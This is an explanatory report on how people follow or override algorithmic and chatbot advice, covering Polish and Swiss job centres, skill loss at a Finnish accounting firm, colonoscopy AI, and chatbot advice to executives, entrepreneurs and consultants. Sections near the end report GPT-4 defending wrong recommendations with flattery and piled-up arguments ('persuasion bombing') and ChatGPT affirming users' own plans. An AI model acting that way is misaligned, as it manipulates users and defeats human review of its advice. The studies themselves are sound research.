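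The scheme ended in 2019, after clerks had been approving its results for five years. Poland's human rights ombudsman had challenged it, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, not just a ministerial regulation, had to specify what data the government collected for profiling. The ruling concerned the system's legal basis, not the quality of its scores.

### Switzerland: caseworkers who ignored the recommendation

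Polish clerks accepted almost every computed result, but job-centre staff do not always defer to a computer. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, tested a statistical system in several Swiss employment offices. It predicted how each unemployed person would fare in the labour market after each available programme, such as a training course, and suggested the best one. The researchers randomly assigned half of the caseworkers in these offices to use the system, while the other half worked as before.

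The caseworkers who had the system kept full discretion and largely ignored its recommendations, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether those recommendations were good. Ignoring them did no harm if the predictions were poor, but if the predictions were accurate, some people missed out on a programme that would have helped them find work.

The Swiss and Polish schemes differed in more than the pressure on staff. Swiss caseworkers were choosing a programme, and presumably had opinions about the options from experience, whereas Polish clerks were assigning people to categories that existed only because of the system. The countries, software and staff also differed, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to discretion. Still, the contrast makes it hard to argue that people can't resist a computed recommendation.

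Behncke, Frölich and Lechner concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to follow such a system. That is sensible if the recommendations have proved better than the caseworkers' own choices. But strong incentives, such as those STAT described at naviHealth, are just as effective at getting staff to follow a wrong recommendation.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Staff may also follow some recommendations and not others for bad reasons. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers at a school, the first two with 605 and 904 participants. Participants saw a prediction that other information contradicted, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The results therefore gave no evidence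 of automation bias.

In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, which the researchers call selective adherence. But they did this with advice from human experts too, so the algorithm was not the cause. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check claims for childcare benefits. This explanation is plausible, but the effect may also be weaker or less reliable than the second experiment suggested.

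If selective adherence occurs in real offices, even fair software can lead to unfair decisions. Suppose the software recommends refusing help to 100 people from a minority and 100 from the majority, and makes the same number of mistakes in each group. If clerks override 10 of the recommendations for the minority and 40 of those for the majority, the office refuses help to 90 people from the minority but only 60 from the majority. No one could detect this difference from the office's overall adherence rate of 75%.

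### What it costs an employee to disagree

A simple model shows why the same person might approve nearly everything in one office and ignore the computer in another. Let p be the chance, in the employee's own opinion, that the computed result is wrong. Let F be the cost to her of following a wrong result, O the cost of overriding a right one, and E the trouble of making any override at all. If she considers only her own interests, she will override when

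p × F > (1 − p) × O + E,

which means that p has to be greater than (O + E) ÷ (O + F).

If her boss treats both kinds of mistake alike and overriding takes no effort, she overrides whenever she thinks the result is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override would get her into nine times as much trouble as a mistaken approval, she has to be more than 90% sure. If E is at least as large as F, she never overrides, even when she is certain the result is wrong.

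The model leaves out much, including conscience. Some naviHealth employees objected to the technology displacing their medical judgement, although they had little to gain by objecting. But the model does show that very high adherence doesn't require automation bias, since an employee can see clearly that a result is wrong and still have good reason to approve it.

Time pressure increases E, because looking closely at one case leaves less time for the others. It was the most common reason the Polish clerks did not act. Software can help by finding the relevant records faster. A UnitedHealthcare committee heard in 2021 that one such tool saved reviewers six to ten minutes per request. The effect depends on whether the employer lets staff spend those minutes on difficult cases or gives them more cases to review.

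Requiring staff to give reasons only for overrides, as RealPage did, also increases E. An employer could reduce this imbalance by asking staff to give reasons for a random sample of approvals too.

Of all the pressures in these cases, a target that requires staff to stay close to the prediction is the most likely to turn approval into a formality, because departing from the prediction counts against them even when they are right. At naviHealth, as STAT describes it, a coordinator who correctly gave a patient another week would have moved further from her target, however strong the evidence for the extra week.

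Blame affects how risky it is for staff to override or follow a computed result. A Polish clerk who changed an unemployed person's computed profile had made a personal decision that a supervisor could question, whereas a clerk who accepted it could point to the system. If the person then stayed unemployed, nobody could easily show that a different profile would have helped. Following a wrong result therefore carried little risk for the clerk. Appeals increase that risk, but only when people use them.

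At naviHealth, the medical director who signed a denial was formally responsible for it, but the target reportedly applied to the coordinator, who decided whether the director saw the case. A court or regulator that examined only the director's decision could find it careful and independent, and miss the pressure that had led the coordinator to refer the case.

The Swiss caseworkers seem to have faced little or no penalty for disagreeing, so their decisions were their own. But the evidence from retail and hiring gives reason to doubt that those decisions were better than the computer's. An employer who removes the pressure to follow a system may just get more overrides that make decisions worse.

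The employer could instead hold staff responsible for both kinds of mistake. naviHealth could give a second doctor, who has not seen the forecast, the records from a random sample of stays, including some that coordinators extended and some that doctors ended. If the second doctor often disagreed with denials that matched the forecast, the first doctors were probably giving it too much weight. If she often thought that patients had stayed too long, the coordinators were probably too generous. This would cost more than counting how closely stays match the forecast, but it would also provide an error rate for patients who never appeal.

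## Lost skills: an accounting firm that withdrew its software

A second doctor can check whether a colleague relied too heavily on a forecast only if she can still judge a patient without one. Some organisations lose that ability. In 2015 an accounting firm in Finland switched off a program that had done one task for its accountants for years, and the accountants found they could no longer do it properly themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described what happened in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and gave a fuller account and an explanation in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They call the firm AccComp and use invented names for its staff.

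### What the program did

AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees, some of whom keep the books for other companies. Their work includes accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over several years, a practice called depreciation. This is complicated in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts of depreciation.

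Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts but €15,000 a year for tax. After two years, the machine is valued at €80,000 in the accounts and €70,000 for tax, and an accountant should have recorded the difference. If nobody has, the figures won't match, and the cause becomes harder to trace every year. The official rules give little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn it mainly by doing it.

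Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand. Then the firm bought a specialised program. An accountant entered the price of an asset and the method of depreciation, and the program calculated the amounts for the accounts and the tax return and recorded the differences between them. It also produced a report laid out like the tax office's form and prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The supplier updated the program when the law changed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that AccComp used it for seven years, although in their 2018 paper they say more than a decade.

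The accountants were legally responsible for the reports and could check them before sending them, so each finished report was in effect a recommendation, but they hardly checked them. Sue, who had worked at AccComp for 15 years, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

### What happened when AccComp withdrew it

The firm withdrew the program, which had not failed, because senior managers wanted to run all the firm's accounting on one system. The system they chose had no special functions for fixed assets, and they did not realise how much the old program did.

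The accountants didn't fully know either. They asked for certain features in the new system but could not list everything they needed. Sue remembered people discussing a "luxury feature" that they decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

The accountants went back to spreadsheets. They often did not know how to calculate or report depreciation, and they did not know that they had to allocate the differences. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. According to the 2018 paper, nobody had made the allocations for two years. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. AccComp had to call in consultants from the supplier whose program it had dropped, and they traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have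 faced sanctions.

AccComp had also lost its best expert, the accountant it had made responsible for keeping up with the rules on fixed assets and teaching them to the others. This person disliked the decision to withdraw the program and left soon afterwards. When the head of the department asked another accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

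The accountants pleaded for the automatic functions to return, but their managers thought that accountants should have these skills themselves. So the accountants began to relearn them. They could still open old client records in the program, and they copied its forms into Excel to work out how it had reached its results. They studied the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments for help. AccComp held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on chamber of commerce courses. This training had been optional while the program was running but was now compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that the firm would not have to start again if someone else left.

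By the middle of 2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and AccComp then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system. The recovery was easier because the old records were still available and the supplier was willing to help. A firm whose program ran only on the supplier's computers might have lost both the records and the supplier's help when it cancelled the contract.

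### What the interviews can show

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. Thirteen of them worked at AccComp, two at the program's supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers were asking about automation in general and learned of the lost skills by chance. This was lucky, because a firm has little reason to invite anyone to study skills it knows its staff have lost.

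Their accounts agreed, and the missing allocations are stronger evidence than anyone's impression of how much they had forgotten. Still, only four interviewees had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody had tested them before the program arrived or while it was in use, so the study relies on their memories of how well they once understood the work. They also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the manual work was.

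At least one of the four, Amy, had never done this work without the program. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count a skill that fails to develop as skill erosion too. But unlike Sue, who had to recover something she once knew, Amy had to learn much of the work for the first time.

The study is good evidence that a competent team can become unable to do part of its job without noticing. It can't show how often this happens or how long it takes.

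### How reliance led to lost skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with causal loops, which are chains of causes that lead back to where they started. A balancing loop reduces the change that set it off, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room, while a reinforcing loop increases it.

The accountants could lighten the burden of fixed-asset work in two ways. They could practise until it became easier, which took a long time, or leave it to the program, which helped at once. Each is a balancing loop, since the burden leads people to do something that reduces it. The researchers compare relying on the program to drinking coffee when the real problem is poor sleep.

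The program kept producing correct reports, so the accountants stopped worrying that it might be wrong. The researchers call this complacency, and they found that it affected three parts of the job:

- **Awareness of the activity.** The accountants stopped following what the program did between their input and the finished report. It could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked.
- **Upkeep of competence.** Amy often stopped listening during training on new rules, because the program would apply them anyway.
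- **Checking of output.** The accountants sent reports to the tax office without examining them. When the tax office had a question, another accountant, Mary, pasted in the answer that the program suggested.

As the accountants paid less attention, they forgot what they had known and did not learn what had changed. The task then became harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to leave it to the program and pay even less attention.

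Managers were part of a second reinforcing loop. Because the program saved time and reduced errors, they saw no need to insist on training or to test anyone's skills, which gave the accountants even less reason to maintain them.

The interviews support each of these steps, but they do not measure how strong any of them was. The researchers chose the basic pattern from management theory while analysing the interviews, because it seemed to fit. They then asked other accountants whether the finished model made sense, and they said it did. This gives the model some support, though people may recognise a familiar story even when something else was the main cause.

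Relying on the program was not enough to cause the loss. An accountant can let software do every calculation and still read the explanations and question the results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues therefore think managers should concentrate on keeping people attentive rather than on avoiding automation.

### Why nobody noticed

The program removed the usual signs that an accountant did not understand her work. The tax office often queried AccComp's reports before the firm had the program. Afterwards queries were rare, and most had a ready answer. An accountant who understood nothing about a report could submit it as successfully as one who understood all of it. The explanations that nobody read may have made things worse, because people felt reassured that they could look up the reasoning if they needed it.

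Managers saw faster work and fewer mistakes. They had also appointed an expert and arranged for training, so the firm seemed to be keeping its knowledge. They would not have seen a high adherence rate as a warning either, since the reports were correct.

Even switching the program off did not immediately reveal the whole problem. An accountant who has forgotten how to do a calculation gets stuck and asks for help, but one who does not know the calculation exists leaves it out and produces a report that looks finished. The plant operators Bainbridge described, whose manual skills faded while they watched machines, at least knew that they might have to take over.

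### Experience and the willingness to follow advice

The accounting researchers Arnold and Sutton predicted something like this in 1998, in their theory of technology dominance. It concerns professionals who use "intelligent decision aids", programs that help with expert judgements. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarise it, people tend to rely on such a program when the task is complex, they know the program well and it suits the way they think about the task. The theory predicts that long use will then hold back the growth of knowledge. AccComp fits this description closely. The causal loops add to the theory by showing how the loss builds up over time and how managers contribute to it.

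Familiarity with the program may be especially important for experts. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury tested a new tool with 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The tool searched 7,000 sets of instructions, suggested the most likely ones and carried out whichever the worker chose. The correct instructions were always on the list, and the top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though the workers did not know this figure. Most of the workers solved the same four kinds of technical problem both by hand and with the tool.

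Overall, the workers solved about as many problems with the tool as without it. Those with moderate experience did significantly better with it, the most experienced did about the same, and the least experienced did worse.

Allen and Choudhury think experience makes people better at judging and using advice but less willing to accept it. Each extra year adds less to this ability than the one before. The least experienced workers often rejected correct suggestions because they could not judge them. The most experienced trusted their own understanding more, and felt responsible for what might happen if an automatic fix brought down an important server. When workers acted on the tool's suggestions, the more experienced ones were more likely to solve the problem.

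Allen and Choudhury acknowledge that the evidence for these reasons is exploratory. They could not randomly assign years of experience, and workers in different grades received different problems.

Sue's complete trust in AccComp's program, despite her long experience, seems to contradict their finding, but she had watched it produce correct reports for years, while the IT workers had received an hour of training on a new tool. Experts may become less reluctant to use a program as they see it work. By the time they trust it, they may have done so little of the work themselves that they are worse at spotting its errors. If so, they are best able to correct the program when it is new, which is also when they are least willing to use it. This explanation would fit both studies, but neither followed the same people from first use to full reliance.

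### Testing people without the machine

Other research on technology dominance has produced mixed results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which long-term users of decision aids knew less about their work, but also one by Sayed that found no loss of skill among people using business-planning software. They suggest that some studies may miss the loss because it stays hidden while the system is running. That is plausible, but critics could use the same argument to dismiss any finding of no loss unless someone tests the users without the system.

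Doctors who perform colonoscopies have provided such a test. They examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This fall of six percentage points, or about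 a fifth of the original rate, is evidently the source of the figure of about 6% in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the season, a longer-term trend or other differences between patients could also explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

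Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill, given that these doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who speculated that overreliance was partly responsible. Inattention can harm a patient as much as lost skill, but a doctor who has only become inattentive could recover quickly once she knew about it.

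A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
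|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, after adjustment for differences between patients where needed. The study can't rule out a moderate loss among the experienced doctors, because the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points. The AI had not improved their results, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, which makes that group's last figure less reliable.

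The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. Together, these studies make it doubtful that AI generally damages doctors' ability to find growths, at least over the periods studied. They are less reassuring about programs like AccComp's, which produced a finished report after accountants entered some figures. A doctor who uses AI still has to guide the camera, look at the bowel and decide what to remove, so she keeps practising most of the skill.

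Beginners need a separate test because they may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) is a randomised study of learning to program with AI. Random assignment can separate the effect of AI from differences between the learners, which was not possible in the accounting case or the Polish study. But the study is more relevant to Amy than to Sue, because it does not test whether experienced people forget what they already know.

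### When losing a skill is no loss

Some lost skills don't matter. Few drivers of automatic cars need to change gear by hand, and practising would take time they could spend on something more useful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology. The software made AccComp's work faster and more accurate for years. The researchers did not calculate whether the later disruption cost more than the software had saved, and it may not have. The accountants' manager valued the knowledge they had regained, but he still favoured automation because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin.

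The argument fails if staff remain responsible for the result. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for reports they did not understand. According to the 2018 paper, a serious mistake could lead to a higher tax bill for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. Accountants in this position need to be able to recognise a wrong report. They must at least know which steps a report should contain, though they may not need to produce one quickly by hand.

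It also fails if the system can go wrong or its owner can withdraw it. Let K be the yearly cost of keeping a skill, p the chance in any year that the firm will suddenly need it, and L the extra loss if nobody has it. Keeping the skill is worthwhile when

p × L > K.

If keeping the accountants in practice costs €10,000 a year, and the firm expects to need their skills about once in 20 years, the practice is worth paying for only if lacking those skills when they are needed would cost more than €200,000. The calculation should also include the higher prices a supplier can charge a firm that can't work without its program.

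AccComp's managers chose when to withdraw the program, so they could have avoided most of the trouble by retraining the accountants shortly before the change, instead of keeping everyone in practice for seven years. But they did not know that the accountants had anything to relearn. They might have found out by asking them to prepare a few clients' reports by hand while the program was still running. Comparing these with the program's versions would have revealed the missing allocations.

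A program that develops a fault or applies an outdated rule may give no warning. Accountants who are responsible for its reports should therefore make this comparison from time to time, even when nobody plans to withdraw the program.

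## Executives and business owners who ask chatbots for advice

AccComp's program only calculated depreciation. Most of the software in the earlier cases was similarly narrow, and so was most of the research on it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises 39 papers in the journal Management Science, for which submissions were due by December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. One is about a program that suggests when investors should rebalance their portfolios, and another is about an app that warns customers before they go overdrawn. A company can test a program like that on thousands of past cases and count how often it is right.

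A chatbot answers almost any question, so a chief executive can ask it on Monday whether to raise prices and on Tuesday whether to close a factory. She can infer little about the second answer from the quality of the first. She may never ask the same kind of question twice, so she can't easily build the sort of record that Meehl wanted.

A chatbot also gives reasons and replies to objections. The bakery manager's screen shows 240 loaves, and she can only accept the number or change it. With a chatbot, she could ask why it suggested 240 and tell it about the roadworks. This is an advantage because her private information can then affect the recommendation. But a fluent explanation can persuade her to accept a bad answer.

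She can also do all this on her own phone. Her employer then sees only the order she places, and if it differs from the ordering software's figure, the log records an ordinary override.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

One experiment compared a chatbot's advice with that of colleagues. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025) describes the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants looked at a chart of the recent price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

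| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up about $5.11 | Down about $2.20 |
| Forecasts that included decimals | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |

The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since a forecast of $142.35 implies more precision than one of $140. The measure is rough because someone who copies a chatbot's figure may copy its decimals without feeling any surer of it. Çelebi reports whether accuracy rose or fell, but not by how much.

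The accuracy result is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because they all forecast the same share price for the same day. Suppose both groups' first forecasts averaged $140 and the share ended the month at $130. The ChatGPT users then made their average forecast worse by adding $5, while the other group improved theirs by subtracting $2. If the share had ended at $160, the same changes would have made the ChatGPT users look like the better forecasters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic about Nvidia, but one month's result isn't enough to establish that the extra optimism is usually a mistake.

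In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues asked language models to forecast short-term returns from past ones. The models gave too much weight to recent performance, although share prices tend to reverse over short periods, and their forecasts were more optimistic than either past or later returns justified. Rewording the question reduced the problem only modestly, according to *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Markus' Academy's notes on a talk Green gave in January. A model with this tendency would probably encourage someone looking at Nvidia's rising chart to expect further gains.

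Parra-Moyano and his colleagues suggest this explanation and several others. The chatbot's detailed, confident answers may have impressed the executives, while those who talked to each other may have moderated their forecasts to avoid looking naive. The experiment did not separate these causes.

Averaging could also explain the improvement after discussion. Discussion tends to pull people's forecasts towards the average, which often cancels some of their errors. For example, if one manager forecasts $120 and another $150, and the price turns out to be $130, they are off by $10 and $20. If they had settled on the average, $135, both would have been off by only $5. The executives who used ChatGPT alone had no colleagues' forecasts to average with their own.

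The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no current market data, so its effect on accuracy is not a reliable guide to the effect of today's chatbots. The researchers recommend that managers consult AI first and then debate the result with colleagues, which is sensible, although no group in the experiment did both.

### Kenyan business owners who chose among the suggestions

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested a chatbot's advice on decisions that affected people's incomes. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose work included selling food, farming and washing cars, and gave a random half of them access to a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to the researchers' account in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management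 Review Middle East).

On average, the adviser had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who were doing well may have gained over 15%. If the two groups are the same size, a 15% gain and a 10% loss average out to a 2.5% gain. That is easy to miss among the normal ups and downs of small businesses, so someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the adviser was harmless.

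The researchers compared weak businesses that had the adviser with weak businesses that didn't, and did the same for strong ones. The fact that weak businesses often recover and strong ones often slip back therefore can't explain the result.

The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they carried out. Suppose the chatbot suggests advertising, new products and lower prices. A food seller who earns 15 shillings on a 100-shilling meal and cuts the price by 10 shillings has to sell three times as many meals to make the same profit. A seller who knows her margins will probably skip the price cut, while one who doesn't may try it first.

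A summary in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* attributes the weaker owners' losses to a lack of judgement, which left them unable to filter out generic or misleading advice. This is plausible, but the owners' choices alone don't show why they made them. Struggling owners may also have lacked the money to carry out the best suggestions, or been desperate enough to try the riskier ones.

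Owners who followed some suggestions and ignored others did not necessarily benefit from choosing. In retail, people with private information added value when they corrected a single number. In Kenya, however, owners had to do most of the work of deciding what suited their business, and some were not good at it. Putting the chatbot in charge would not have solved this at the time. The researchers mention a small vending business that Anthropic, an AI company, handed over to its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sold stock at a loss, gave products away and soon had the shop losing money.

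People may also benefit more from AI if they know their own limits. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) describes a study in which the gains from AI depended on both workers' ability and how accurately they judged it. An owner who is bad at pricing, for example, is more likely to ask someone to check a proposed discount if she knows she is bad at it.

### Consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the wrong task

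Consultants at Boston Consulting Group had more training than most small business owners, and a chatbot still misled many of them. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits a randomised trial with 758 of the firm's consultants. The researchers first released the study in 2023, and a journal published it in March 2026. The trial tested GPT-4, so the recent publication date doesn't make it evidence about current chatbots.

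One task was to develop and market a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of its parts, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other was a brand strategy case in which consultants would reach the wrong answer if they relied on the figures in a spreadsheet and missed clues in some interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts.

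GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clues, and many consultants accepted its conclusion. Those who received the introduction scored lower, which suggests that firms may not be able to solve the problem with training. The introduction may have made them more willing to trust the answers, but these results can't confirm that.

BCG's own 2023 account adds that consultants did not challenge GPT-4's output even after a warning that it could be wrong, and that on creative tasks, people did best when they did not try to improve the output. Leaving GPT-4's answer alone therefore helped them on the creative task but hurt them on the other, and nothing on the screen showed which kind of task they were doing.

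In the trial, consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by 31% with GPT-4, compared with 11% for those in the upper half. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the Kenyan result. A consultant could hand in much of what GPT-4 wrote, and a well-written marketing plan scored well whoever had written it. A Kenyan owner had to choose a suggestion, pay for it and find customers who liked the result. Weaker workers may therefore gain most when the chatbot's text is the finished product, and lose when they have to judge whether its advice suits their circumstances.

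### What happens when a user objects

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of what happened when BCG consultants questioned a chatbot's recommendations. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse an imaginary company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because it includes those who did not try to check the answers.

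When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support its first recommendation. When they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same recommendation. If they kept going, its replies combined claims of credibility, more arguments and friendlier language. Some replies included the sentence "You are correct in your assessment" without changing the conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

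Downes, a commentator on learning technology, objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the case may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend her approach against a professor. His first objection is sound, since later models may respond differently to criticism. The second is weaker if the study used the same brand case as the larger trial, as it appears to have done, because most consultants without AI reached the answer the researchers considered correct.

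Some of these replies were reasonable, since a consultant who asks for justification should expect to get it, and extra evidence is useful if the recommendation is right. The problem was that GPT-4 gave the same kind of support for wrong recommendations. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which is much too broad a conclusion to draw from one model and one task. Still, the study shows why a person shouldn't take a long, patient reply as a sign that the chatbot has reconsidered.

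A consultant can check an answer better by going back to the interview notes. The researchers also recommend using a second AI system to criticise the first one's output. How much this helps depends on whether the second system catches errors the consultant misses. Suppose the consultant and the second system each catch half of a chatbot's errors. If they do so independently, only a quarter of the errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, half still get through, and people at the company may think it is better protected than it is.

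### Evidence from a newer model

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with ChatGPT-5.5, a much newer model. The 572 participants were members of the public, not managers. Those who had a decision to make entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed this with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

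People who talked to ChatGPT rated it much more trustworthy and rational than people who talked to a human adviser rated theirs. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for a human adviser, and gave facts and reasons more often. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences in donations was statistically significant, but the evidence that ChatGPT had no effect is also fairly weak.

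ChatGPT also affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount in a conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that people suggested. Maier and his colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's point of view.

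This makes it hard for a company to test a chatbot. Even if the company likes the chatbot's answers to 20 standard questions, a manager who describes her own plan in a conversation may receive quite different advice, which may repeat her own opinion with better arguments.

This differs from the BCG study, in which GPT-4 stuck to its own recommendation when consultants questioned it. The people in the lottery were instead describing their own plans. A chatbot could support whichever answer came first, whether its own or the user's. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies used different models and tasks.

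Deciding how much of a lottery prize to donate is also a poor substitute for running a company, because there is no correct answer and most people already know how generous they want to be. Trials of business advice with newer tools are under way. In June, Anderson (2026) registered *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, a randomised trial in which entrepreneurs in Kampala use a language model to understand their customers and increase demand. Cirera (2026) plans a final survey in 2027 for *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*. Until results from such trials are available, the best evidence on how chatbot advice affects profits comes from GPT-4 in 2023.

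### What executives say about their own reliance

Surveys are more up to date than these trials, but they rely on self-reports, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Dan Adika, chief executive of the software company WalkMe, says he gets almost total silence when he asks a room of software executives whether they use AI in a meaningful way. He mentions a Gartner survey that put this kind of use at around 8%. A manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up a memo before every meeting could honestly say that she uses AI every day but not in a meaningful way.

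How much people say they trust an adviser is also a poor guide to how much the advice influences them. In the lottery experiment, people trusted ChatGPT much more than they trusted a human adviser, but donated about the same amount whichever one advised them. The pilots in the engine-fire trial acted on the alert and later said it was not enough to base a decision on. To find out how much executives rely on chatbots, a researcher would need to record their decisions before and after they consult one.

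### Advice the organisation doesn't know about

Companies often can't do this because they don't know when someone has consulted a chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies the problem this creates for the official adviser, such as a company's planning team or forecasting software.

Suppose a planning team correctly expects a product to sell 100 units. The manager who places the order also starts with an estimate of 100, and she averages all the figures she has. If she asks a chatbot and it suggests 130, she will order 110. If the team knew this, it could recommend 70, because the average of 100, 70 and 130 is 100. But if she had not asked the chatbot, a recommendation of 70 would lead her to order only 85, so no single recommendation produces the right order in both cases.

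Let p be the chance that she consults the chatbot, and t the weight she gives it divided by the combined weight of her own estimate and the team's. If r is the right quantity and S is the chatbot's figure, the smallest average squared error that the team can achieve is

p(1 − p)t² × (r − S)² ÷ [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p].

In the example, t is one half and r − S is −30. If the manager asks the chatbot half the time, the team's best recommendation is about 91, which gives an average squared error of about 35. Recommending 100 would give an error of 50. The lowest achievable error is zero when p is 0 or 1, so in this model the error comes from the team's uncertainty about whether she asked.

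The model assumes that the team knows the right answer and can predict what the chatbot will suggest. If the chatbot is closer to the right answer than the team is, a team that tries to cancel out its influence will make the order worse. A manager who discovered that her planning team was distorting its figures would also have good reason to stop believing them. The company could avoid most of these problems by letting managers disclose without penalty that they have used a chatbot.

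Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people forecast quantities for an imaginary city. When participants saw recommendations from both an official AI and a personal one, they gave some weight to each and about a third to their own first estimate. When they had to take an extra step to consult the personal AI, some didn't try and others tried but failed. A crude version of the counteracting strategy reduced the average error in their final forecasts but did not eliminate it.

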